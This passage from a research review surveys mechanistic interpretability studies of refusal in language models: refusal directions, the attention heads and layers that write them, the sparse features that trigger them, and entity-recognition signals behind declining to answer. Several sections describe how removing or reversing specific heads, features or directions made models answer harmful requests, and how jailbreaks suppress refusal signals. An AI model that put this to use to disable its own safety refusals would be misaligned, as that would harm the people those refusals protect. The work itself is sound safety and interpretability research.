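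The remaining layers also keep some effect in two models, 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen. Siu and colleagues suggest that these models encode refusal more redundantly. At the start of their search, leaving out any single layer made almost no difference in any of the four models, which also indicates redundancy.

There is also no single definite set of layers. Many steps of the search ended in ties, so the researchers repeated it, choosing randomly between tied layers. Over four runs per model, 8 to 12 layers were always in the set and another 3 to 9 were in some sets but not others. The researchers also varied the thresholds that stop the search. They write that the results stayed within about five points, which is true for most settings but not for the one that produced the smallest sets overall. At that setting, three of the models had sets of 7 to 9 layers, and the share of harmful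 requests they answered was 13 to 20 points lower than at the standard setting. The effect seems to shrink gradually as the set gets smaller, so there is no sign of a small core of layers that produces all of it.

The refusal direction is barely more concentrated than a random one by the paper's second kind of sparsity. In each model, 51% to 54% of the residual stream's coordinates hold 95% of the direction's squared length, and acting on those coordinates alone works almost as well as using all of them. A vector whose coordinates are drawn at random from a normal distribution needs about 55% of them to reach 95%.

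One result suggests that the layers inside and outside the set play different roles. Preventing every upstream layer of Phi-4-mini from writing along the refusal direction lowered its accuracy by 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 points on the school mathematics test GSM8K. Restricting the intervention to the set lowered accuracy by only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The other layers may therefore use this direction for purposes unrelated to refusal. However, the smaller intervention also acted on only about half of the coordinates, which may explain some of the difference.

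### Head by head in OLMo-3

The analyses above treat each attention layer as one component, whether one of its heads writes along the direction or all of them do. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) splits the attention layers of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct into heads and measures their contributions to a difference-in-means direction at layer 16, taken at the chat-format token just before the reply. The usual formula for a head's contribution doesn't apply to OLMo-3, because the model normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. With that formula, the heads' contributions added up to about three times the true total. After a correction for the normalisation, their sum matched it almost exactly.

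Head 16.23 (layer 16, head 23) wrote more than twice as much along the refusal direction as any other head, but it accounted for only 11.7% of the heads' total on a score that closely follows the size of each write. The top ten heads accounted for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLP layers contributed 38% of the whole write. One of the top ten heads wrote against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) similarly reports that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models write strongly against refusal.

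Reblitz-Richardson describes the writing of the refusal direction in OLMo-3 as distributed, whereas the other four models were labeled concentrated. The measurements conflict less than the labels do. OLMo-3 has more than 500 heads up to layer 16, so 67 heads are about 12% of them, which could be called sparse. The top ten are all in layers 11 to 16, so an analysis of whole layers would probably also have found a few important attention layers. But OLMo-3 is not concentrated if the term means that a handful of heads write most of the direction.

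The word "necessary" needs care here because, in the same study, removing the direction from the stream at layer 16 alone did not reduce refusals. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model newly refused 33 and newly answered 17, which raised its refusal rate from 62% to 78%. All the changed replies were coherent. In a separate test on other prompts, removing the direction from everything the model writes to the stream did stop it from refusing. The layers after 16 may therefore rebuild the direction or respond to its absence in other ways, so a list of the components that write it by layer 16 may leave out some that affect the reply.

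### Important heads early in the model

Some heads have large effects on refusal even though they sit many layers before the one where researchers measure the direction. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues disabled each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat in turn. Nearly all made no difference, but one in layer 2 had a large effect. Disabling the most important head for each request raised the rate at which the model answered harmful requests from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, which comes from the same base model, the rate rose from 27% to 55%.

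These figures depend heavily on how the researchers disabled a head. For the main result, they made it attend equally to all tokens, so it wrote an average over the whole prompt. They also tried shrinking a head's output almost to zero. When they selected heads for a whole set of requests, equal attention raised the share of requests answered by 58 to 72 points, while shrinking the output changed it by at most 3 points. Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads mainly extract information from the request, and that redundancy hides the effect of removing their output. Another possibility is that a head with equal attention writes a vector that later layers never normally receive, which disrupts refusal more than losing the head's output would. The two methods selected largely different heads, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Neither score uses a refusal direction,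 so the study doesn't show whether the head in layer 2 writes along it.

Safety training may have changed these heads little. Zhou and colleagues put the base model's attention weights into the chat model, and it remained nearly as safe, which agrees with what Su and colleagues found for other concepts. The refusal direction can still be new. In OLMo-3, the corresponding direction in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final one. Perhaps safety training mostly changes what the heads read, or what MLP layers do with the heads' output, but no study has tested this using the direction and heads of the same model.

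Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced the refusal direction back to the first layer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat. They started from the direction in a middle layer of each model and multiplied it by the transposed OV matrices of earlier heads, one layer at a time, which gave every head its own version of the direction. They then compared each head's output along its version on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered.

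In Llama 3, 80 of the 416 heads responded differently to harmful and harmless requests, and the difference was about the same whether or not the model refused. Another 21 responded less when the model answered, and 17 responded more. The counts for Llama 2 were 43, 20 and 19 of 480 heads. Most of the heads that responded less were in the first four layers, while those that responded more were mainly in layers 5 to 12. Part of the refusal direction thus persists in the middle layers even when the model answers. Suppressing a small group of the early heads ended most refusals in both models, while suppressing random heads rarely did.

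The intervention is good evidence that the early heads can control refusal. It pushed the heads' outputs in the opposite direction instead of deleting them, so it shows that these heads can prevent refusal but not that refusal normally depends on them. The tracing is weaker evidence, and not only because it omits MLP layers, as the researchers mention. The direction passed to each earlier layer is a sum over heads that ignores how strongly each head attends. It also leaves out the direct route through the residual stream. Suppose a head in layer 3 writes directly along the direction measured in layer 12, and no later layer changes what it wrote. Direct attribution would count that write in full, but this calculation ignores it because it counts only signals that pass through another head in every layer in between. An early head's score therefore doesn't measure its share of the refusal direction.

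*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives the clearest example of a head that direct attribution misses. It traces political censorship and refusals of harmful requests in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen, head 17.17 ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by its direct effect on the output logits over 120 pairs of prompts. Yet it had the strongest combined effect of the ten candidates that Frank tested by swapping activations in both directions. Removing it reduced the contributions of five of six later heads. Head 17.17 attends to the sensitive word, while the later heads attend mainly to formatting tokens and strengthen the signal.

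Head 17.17's rank also depends on the direction used for the projection. It came second among all heads up to layer 17 when Frank projected outputs onto the difference between the model's activations on sensitive and control prompts, but it can rank near 300th along another direction.

Frank's study uses the term gate heads for 17.17 and its counterparts in the other two models. These heads had small effects on what the models wrote. Swapping the activation of 17.17 moved the measure by about 1% in one direction and 0.3% in the other. Removing the gate head in Phi-4-mini left all 30 test refusals. Intervening on 26 heads still left 18 of 30, and a similar intervention on a group of heads in Gemma-2-2B left 29 of 30. As with the six heads identified in Llama 2 three years earlier, researchers could identify heads that take part in refusal but could not stop most refusals by removing them.

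### Late MLP layers and the choice of contrast

All these traces of a direction stop in the middle of the model, so they can't show what later layers write. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that early attention layers make harmful and harmless requests easier to separate in the residual stream, while late MLP layers write most strongly along the refusal measure. Patching early attention outputs shifted the final refusal score, and restoring the later MLP outputs undid much more of that shift than restoring the later attention outputs did. This is compatible with the large attention writes in the four models of Siu and colleagues, because those directions come from middle layers, before the late MLP layers write.

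In another example from the same paper, a probe could read harmfulness from an MLP layer's output even though adding that output to the residual stream made harmful and harmless requests no easier to separate there. The MLP layer may have received this information from the attention layer before it rather than computed it.

Contrasting harmful with harmless requests also limits what a trace can find, because a head that writes along the resulting direction may only signal that a request is harmful. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) extracted a second direction from harmful requests alone, by comparing those that Qwen3-4B refused with those it answered. Harmful and harmless requests were easy to separate at every token and layer, but refused and answered harmful requests became separable only in later layers, at a few tokens after the request, and only with the model's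 step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Yan and colleagues then selected heads that attend strongly to the empty space where the reasoning would have been. Most of these heads were in the lower layers, and removing them lowered the refusal score more than removing random heads did. Every request in this comparison was harmful, so a difference in harmfulness can't explain the result. But the study selected heads by their attention patterns and didn't measure how much each head writes along the refusal direction.

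## The features that trigger refusal

The heads and layers that write the refusal direction respond to something earlier in the prompt, perhaps a word for a weapon, a hint of fraud or the overall purpose of the request. Several studies have looked for these triggers among sparse features, because the texts that activate a feature most strongly roughly indicate what it responds to.

### The refusal gradient

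Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They computed the difference-in-means direction $\hat d$ at layer 15, at the last token before the reply. The refusal score is the projection at that point, $R=\hat d\cdot x_T^{(15)}$.
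2. They took the gradient of $R$ with respect to the residual stream at layer 5, which gives a vector $g_t$ for every token $t$ of the prompt.
3. They scored each sparse feature by the dot product of its direction $d_i$ with the gradient, summed over the tokens:

$$s_i=\sum_t d_i\cdot g_t$$

4. They added high-scoring features to the prompt's tokens at layer 5, one feature at a time, and checked whether the model refused.

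A feature scores high if making it slightly more active at layer 5 would raise the refusal score ten layers later. The gradient passes through everything in between, so the method doesn't require identifying which heads and MLP layers carry the effect.

One of the prompts was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers with friendly advice. The table lists the features with the most extreme scores, with shortened versions of their automatically generated descriptions.

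| Five highest scores | Five lowest scores |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | Social gestures |
| Sexual violence | Farewells |
| Control and domination | Receiving visitors or information |
| The verb "pursue" | Notifications in programming |
| Military attacks | Greetings |

Most of the high-scoring features would make a hug threatening, and most of the low-scoring ones would make it more obviously friendly. When Lee, Breck and Arditi added the sexual-content feature, the model's stated reason for refusing was that it doesn't write sexually explicit material. With the domination feature, the stated reason was that hugging someone without consent is assault.

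In the other two prompts, the user asked how to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory and how to get a client to pay for a service. The high-scoring features for the first prompt included death, infectious disease and apocalypse, and those for the second included danger, scams and concealment. Adding the infectious-disease feature made the model refuse to help with "a potentially dangerous pathogen". Adding the scam feature made it refuse to explain how to scam people, although the user had only asked about being paid.

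A stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a refusal, because models can justify refusals that researchers have forced on them, for example by citing the dangers of yoga. But here the reason changed with the feature while the prompt stayed the same, so the features probably change what the request appears to be about, and the model then refuses that apparent request in the usual way. There is also evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of the replies. For the hugging prompt, adding any of the top three features raised the refusal score more than adding randomly chosen features did.

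### Possible triggers and actual triggers

The score $s_i$ doesn't depend on whether a feature is active on the prompt. Suppose the sexual-content feature has a score of 0.5 but an activation of zero, while the social-gesture feature has a score of −0.2 and an activation of 8 at a single token. The first ranks at the top but contributes nothing to the refusal score, and the second lowers it by about 1.6. Multiplying the dot product at each token by the feature's activation there would estimate the feature's contribution. The ranking therefore identifies features that could trigger a refusal, but they had not done so here, because the unmodified model answered all three prompts.

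Applying the method to requests that the model does refuse would be more informative, but Lee, Breck and Arditi suspect that the refusal score is already saturated on such prompts. Small changes to any one feature would then barely affect the score, and the gradient would reveal little.

They also acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They wrote the three prompts by hand to lie close to the border of refusal, chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and summed over tokens in a way that can hide which word mattered. In reply to a reader, one of them described the prompts as "very cherry-picked". They thought the method was sensitive to phrasing and did not expect it to find very interpretable features for prompts further from the border. The study is best read as showing that some features with recognisable meanings can cause refusal, but it doesn't show how most refusals arise.

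### Features shared by seven kinds of harm

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for refusal features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that the models refuse. In each layer, they kept the ten features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each feature affected the first word of the reply, since refusals in these models usually begin with "I". Their baseline was the same prompt with the refusal direction removed, so they did not need a harmless prompt of equal length.

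Each prompt's set consisted of the 20 features with the largest estimated effects. Reversing their activations made the models answer many harmful requests. In Gemma, without the restriction to aligned features, attribution patching picked out features for topics such as creativity and programming syntax, which had much less effect on refusal. Yeo and colleagues selected and tested the features on the same prompts, so the results show that small sets exist for given prompts but not how well one set would work on new ones.

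To separate the triggers from the features they feed into, they built a set of 20 features for each of seven categories of harm, such as fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven features appeared in all seven sets for Gemma, and ten did for Llama. They called these refusal features and the rest harm features. Intervening on the refusal features reduced refusal in every category, and by more than intervening on that category's harm features.

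Next, they reversed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the chat-format tokens after the request, where the refusal features are most active. As a control, they did the same with random feature sets 100 times as large.

| Model | Fall in refusal features, harm features reversed | Fall in refusal features, random features reversed | Fall in probability of "I", harm features reversed | Fall in probability of "I", random features reversed |
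|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the harm features act partly through the refusal features. About half of the refusal features' activation remained, so either other features also drive them or the 20 chosen for each category didn't include all the relevant ones.

The names "harm" and "refusal" reflect only whether a feature appeared in all seven sets, and the features' descriptions don't always match them. One of Llama's refusal features responds to violence and the consequences of conflict, and another to advertising. Some harm features shared by several categories concern legal terms or consequences. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the path from harm to refusal may pass through legality and then consequences, but they didn't test this.

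Considering only features aligned with the refusal direction is a larger limitation, because a feature can cause other components to write that direction without resembling it. The harm features that Yeo and colleagues found had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with the refusal direction, close to the 0.23 for the refusal features. These harm features may be only the triggers most similar to that direction.

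### How many features it takes

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for larger sets of features in the same two models, using 861 harmful prompts. They again started with the features most aligned with the refusal direction, and added more from each layer until removing the whole set made the model answer. They then tested the features in random blocks of five and discarded the blocks that barely affected the probability of "I". Across all prompts, 2,538 different features remained for Gemma and 110 for Llama. Removing each prompt's own set ended refusal on 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama, while removing equal numbers of random active features ended it on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

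Gemma's much higher feature count largely reflects how the search was set up, so it is weak evidence that refusal depends on far more features in Gemma than in Llama. Prakash and colleagues allowed up to 200 features per layer for Gemma and only 10 for Llama, because Llama's output became garbled with more. The features they list for Llama come from layers 2 to 12. Ten from each of those 11 layers would make exactly 110, so Llama's count may be the size of the starting pool.

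Finally, they looked for features that interact with the ones already found. They trained a factorization machine, a model that predicts a label from single features and pairs of features, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Adding the features it grouped with the earlier ones brought the totals to 2,702 for Gemma and 556 for Llama. An earlier version of the paper reported 3,178 and 1,509, which is another reason not to treat any of these totals as the number of features that refusal depends on.

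Many of the features also have no obvious connection with harm. Of Llama's 110, 14 concerned harm, violence, safety or sex, 26 concerned punctuation or programming, and 59 fitted none of the researchers' themes. Removing the sets raised Llama's average loss on general text from 2.46 to 3.35, whereas removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. The model therefore probably needs some of these features for ordinary text.

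### Features that become active when others are removed

Of the features that the search identified as important, 77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, refusal ended on 372 prompts instead of about 600 in Llama, and on 103 instead of about 280 in Gemma. This is surprising because removing an inactive feature should have no effect.

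They conclude that removing some features switches on others, which then restore refusal. This would be self-repair among features, similar to what Rushing and Nanda found among attention heads. It would also mean that one can't find all the triggers by looking only at the features active on a normal run.

About 74% of the silent features in Llama became active on special tokens of the chat format, and nearly all of those did so on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the residual stream at the first token is the same for every prompt and can't contain any information about the request. A feature that becomes active there can't be a backup detector of harm in the request. Its activation is more likely a side effect of removing other features at this token, which Yeo and colleagues excluded from their own analysis because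 its activations are abnormally large.

The same features can still influence refusal, because later tokens attend to the first one. When Prakash and colleagues forced these features to be active on the first token, Gemma called meditation illegal and refused to discuss its benefits, while Llama's replies broke down into repeated words. In Gemma, the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, and the first token accounted for only 16% of the activity, so real compensation is more plausible in that model. Removing the features from the final stage hardly changed the earlier ones in Gemma but greatly reduced them in Llama. The researchers take this as a sign that Gemma has several separate paths to refusal.

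### Refusing for different reasons

Models also refuse requests that aren't harmful, for example because the request is incomplete or asks a text model to look at a picture. Refusals because the model doesn't know a fact have their own literature. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. Six concerned safety or policy, two the model's abilities, two unclear or unanswerable requests, and one excessive caution. For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction against harmless prompts.

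In Gemma, the directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but many other pairs had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. The direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13 with the general safety direction. Repeated samples from one category gave directions with average similarities above 0.95, so these differences aren't noise. The categories fell into two groups: safety and policy, and requests that the model can't fulfil or that make no sense.

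Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse, and the directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about being an AI, and the one from incomplete requests mostly produced statements that the request was unclear. The pattern was less clean in the other two models. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single control for whether the model refuses. However, their main comparison uses strengths at which the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, so the directions' refusal rates could hardly differ. At lower strengths in Gemma, the safety directions caused more refusals of harmless requests than the others did.

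To explain how different directions can have similar effects, Joad and colleagues ranked sparse features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They compared the top 1,000 features for each category in three layers of Gemma. All 11 lists for layer 20 shared 893 features. The other features appeared in only some lists, often just one.

A shared core with specific additions would explain the geometry. Suppose each direction is the sum of one shared feature and one category-specific feature, all perpendicular and of equal length:

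$$d_1=(1,1,0),\qquad d_2=(1,0,1)$$

These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is typical of the measured values. Adding either one increases the shared feature by the same amount, so both would cause refusal if refusal depends on that feature. The features specific to each direction could still change the wording of the refusal.

The overlap of 893 features is probably too high. In the autoencoders that Prakash and colleagues used for the smaller Gemma, only about 40 to 80 features are active at a token on average. If far fewer than 1,000 features separate refused from answered prompts, the rest of each list would be features that differ little or not at all, and ties could put the same ones in every list. The lists for ten of the categories also used the same harmless prompts for contrast, which could add to the overlap.

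Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the ten highest-ranked features in each setting. Features that recurred across settings concerned harmful content, disinformation, impossible knowledge and missing input. More specific features concerned harassment and anonymous threats for hate speech, exact predictions for requests that treat the model as a person, and audio transcription for unsupported requests. GPT-4's description of a shared feature could change with the examples it saw. It described one feature as detecting harmful public messages when it saw examples from all the datasets, but as detecting unsupported media when it saw only requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may respond to something that both kinds of request contain, such as a command to produce a particular kind of work.

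These features also come from the token just before the reply, so some may reflect the coming refusal more than what triggered it. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a refusal direction down into features for hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of them, which produces the standard opening of a refusal, has the causal effect. Features like these describe how the model declines and would be poor candidates for triggers.

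### A meeting point for many triggers

If many separate triggers lead to one refusal direction, finding the direction doesn't imply that the model has one general detector of harm. It may have separate features for scams, infectious disease and other dangers, which share only their effect on later layers. This would help explain why removing the direction prevents refusal much more effectively than removing individual heads or features.

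Refusal can look diffuse when feature contributions are averaged over prompts, even if a single feature accounts for it on each prompt. Suppose ten topic features each become active on a different tenth of harmful requests, and each raises the refusal score by 2.0 when active. Averaged over all requests, every feature contributes 0.2, or 10% of the total. The averages would be the same if all ten features contributed 0.2 on every request. Yeo and colleagues' feature sets for individual prompts are better suited to distinguishing these cases. Their results lie between the two, with several shared features and several that depend on the topic.

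In a model with many triggers, a harmful request might fail to activate any of them, or it might activate them without producing the usual signal in later layers. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests disguised as harmless ones with explicit versions that the model refused. When the disguise worked, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. The harm features were 49% less active in Gemma but only 10% less active in Llama. Gemma may often have failed to detect the harm, while in Llama the harm features remained active without leading to refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* reports that a sparse pattern in earlier layers often persists when an attack suppresses the final refusal signal in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. A monitor that reads the triggers as well as the refusal direction might catch such cases, which the refusal direction alone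 would miss.

The features that trigger refusal probably converge at more than one point. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety-derived direction from Gemma, it still declined 34% to 45% of the requests in the four categories that concern the model's abilities or unclear questions. In the safety and policy categories, at most 15% of refusals remained. Removing a direction derived from a single category ended at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals across all the categories. Directions from mixed prompts did better. Removing the best one ended 81% of refusals, but the result varied considerably with the choice of prompts.

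None of the larger feature searches traced its triggers to particular heads or MLP layers. The same heads may write the refusal direction for fraud, violence and disease, with different features feeding them, or each topic may have its own heads. Testing this would require removing one topic's triggers and measuring how much each head's contribution to the direction falls.

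## Whether the model recognises an entity

Chat models also decline some harmless questions because they lack the facts, such as questions about an athlete they don't know. If they don't decline, they often invent an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal that might determine whether a model declines or invents an answer, and found sparse features that respond to whether the model recognises a name.

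### Sorting names by what the model can recall

"Do I Know This Entity?" tests the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 models on about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, by having them complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counts as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it gets all of them wrong. The paper discards the rest. The labels therefore describe what the model can recall, not how famous an entity is, although a lucky guess can still put an entity in the wrong group.

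Next, they recorded which sparse features were active at the last token of each name, using the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Let $f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$ be the share of known entities of type $t$ on which feature $j$ is active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$ the share of unknown ones. The feature's score is its separation on the type where it does worst:

$$s_j=\min_t\left(f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}-f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}\right)$$

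A feature that is active on 70% of known players and 10% of unknown ones, but on 40% of both known and unknown songs, scores zero. Subtracting the known percentage from the unknown one instead gives the score for unknown-entity features. Features active on more than 2% of random tokens were excluded. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the separation between known and unknown entities increased up to about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off, and the features that worked for all four entity types were concentrated in the middle layers.

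The best known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best unknown-entity feature is active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". In the smaller Gemma model, the known-entity feature was active on 6% of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity feature on 53%. At least 41% of the songs therefore activated neither feature.

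The features might respond only to how predictable a name's tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found that token predictability had a correlation of 0.067 with the known-entity feature and zero with the unknown-entity feature. They call both correlations negligible, but the known-entity feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, which keeps any correlation small. If the feature were simply on or off, 0.067 would mean that the tokens it responds to are, on average, nearly one standard deviation more predictable than the rest. The test is more convincing for the unknown-entity feature.

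### Declining and inventing on demand

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities, adding each feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the chat-format tokens after the question. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of the questions. It also made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made the model decline slightly less often than usual, and it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the known-entity direction did not make the model decline less often.

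They also edited the smaller model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model then declined to answer much less often. As with the refusal direction, this edit doesn't show which components write along the unknown-entity direction.

Google trained the autoencoders on the base model, and Ferrando and colleagues also used that model to choose the features. The features nevertheless control when the chat model declines to answer, a behaviour that Google encouraged during fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused an existing familiarity signal. Similarly, safety training seems to have made little change to the attention heads involved in refusing harmful requests.

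### Attention to the name

To find out what reads the features, Ferrando and colleagues patched activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones. Early attention heads gather information from a name's tokens at its last token, and later heads carry the entity's attributes from there to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, later head 18.5 in the smaller Gemma model raises the logits of "Clippers" and "Raptors", and later head 20.3 raises those of "NBA" and "basketball".

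Both heads attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-entity feature at a known name lowers their attention to that name, and adding the known-entity feature at an unknown name raises it. For each case, the table shows in how many of ten comparisons the average change across later heads was significantly larger than the change from a random feature.

| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
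|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The one weak result concerns the top unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked feature lowered attention significantly in nine of ten comparisons.

This trace runs almost entirely forward, from the features to the heads that read them and then to the answer. It doesn't identify the heads, MLP layers or neurons that write the familiarity signal at the last token of a name. It goes back only as far as the early heads that gather the name's tokens, which presumably supply part of the input.

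### Effects at normal strength

The steering vectors in the experiments on declining to answer had about twice the norm of the residual stream. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same two features, in layers 13 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, also matter at the strengths they reach on ordinary prompts. They first reproduced the earlier result that steering with the unknown-entity feature makes the chat model decline more questions about unknown entities, with the share rising from 33% to 79%.

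Setting the feature at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its normal range raised declining by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to the much higher value that steering produces raised declining by 12 points. Setting a harmful-request refusal direction to the value it normally takes on refused prompts raised refusal by 29 points, so the test can detect effects at normal strength.

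In the main experiment, they paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the feature's values between them. They did the same with difference-in-means directions between known and unknown entities at layer 15. "Installing" means copying the value from the unknown entity into the question about the known one, and "removing" means the reverse. The table shows the share of the natural gap in declining between unknown and known entities that each swap accounted for. This gap was 28 points in Gemma and 45 in Llama.

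| What they swapped | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference in means, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for single features differs reliably from zero. In Llama, the difference-in-means direction is nearly sufficient to make the model decline, but the model hardly depends on it at this token, as expected if other tokens or directions carry the same information. In Gemma, the direction is more necessary than sufficient for the behaviour. These swaps change one token at one layer, so they may underestimate a signal that spans several tokens or layers. Tracing what writes either of the two published features would explain little of Gemma's behaviour on ordinary prompts. The difference-in-means direction is a better target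 for tracing.

### Declining by default

Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace the same decision backwards in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises that it can't find a record of such a person. When given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it writes "Pickleball".

The graph for the start of the apology leads back to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant lacks information or questions a user's premise. These features receive direct input from features that are active on almost any text in chat format, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also promote declining, and they receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names.

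When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. In experiments, activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

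Some experiments did not fit this account. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline. The interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal activations, which the researchers take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li similarly found that the unknown-entity feature in Gemma had little effect at normal strength.

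### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

When a model knows a name but not the answer, a signal that responds to names can stop it from declining to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. As the researchers suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active, until eventually the model declined.

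Suppose the chat format contributes 6 to a "can't answer" feature, which is active when its total input is positive. An unfamiliar name adds 2, so the total for Batkin is 8 and the model declines. Jordan's name subtracts 10 and Karpathy's subtracts 7, leaving −4 and −1. The feature is off for both, although the model knows the answer only for Jordan. Halving the contribution from Karpathy's name raises the total to 2.5, and the feature switches on.

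Errors about familiar subjects may be harder to train away than errors about unfamiliar ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models to decline 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly and to keep their answers to 1,000 they had answered correctly. When the wrong answers concerned unfamiliar subjects, the training carried over to only 28% of errors about familiar ones. Training on errors about familiar subjects carried over to only 33% of new errors of the same kind. The paper suggests that these errors have no consistent internal pattern because the activations mostly reflect the particular subject.

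Bielik, a family of Polish models, also shows the gap between recognising a name and knowing facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests four of these models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Linear probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. But the number of famous athletes about whom a model gave only correct answers rose from 0 of 42 in the smallest model to 19 in the largest. The models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes. A strong familiarity signal thus doesn't lead a model to decline unless something connects the two.

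### The wording of a refusal to answer

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei started instead with a direction for declining to answer. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after its training data ended. The same model graded the responses in a separate run, counting 235 correct answers, 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals. All 147 refusals were to questions about recent events. The model got 102 of the 153 obscure facts wrong and declined none, so whether it declines apparently depends more on dates than on gaps in its knowledge.

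Kazei trained a probe on the activation just before the reply to distinguish declined questions from wrongly answered ones. The ten tokens whose logits the probe's direction raises most are all forms of "as", because nearly all the model's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". On 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, adding the direction at 0.9 times the norm of the residual stream made 97% of the replies begin that way, but the model declined only 30% of the questions. Inserting the opening words as text instead had about the same effect. Subtracting the direction made the model answer most of 30 declined questions wrongly, while 93% of 30 correct answers stayed correct.

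Of the wording features that a sparse autoencoder finds in this direction, only the one for the standard opening ranked in the top eight by all three of Kazei's measures. Adding its direction at about half the length of the residual stream made the model begin its responses to all 30 wrongly answered test questions with words typical of a refusal. The apology feature was active on 97% of the declined questions, but adding its direction never produced "Sorry". For most of the other features, the only evidence of a role is that they correlate with declining.

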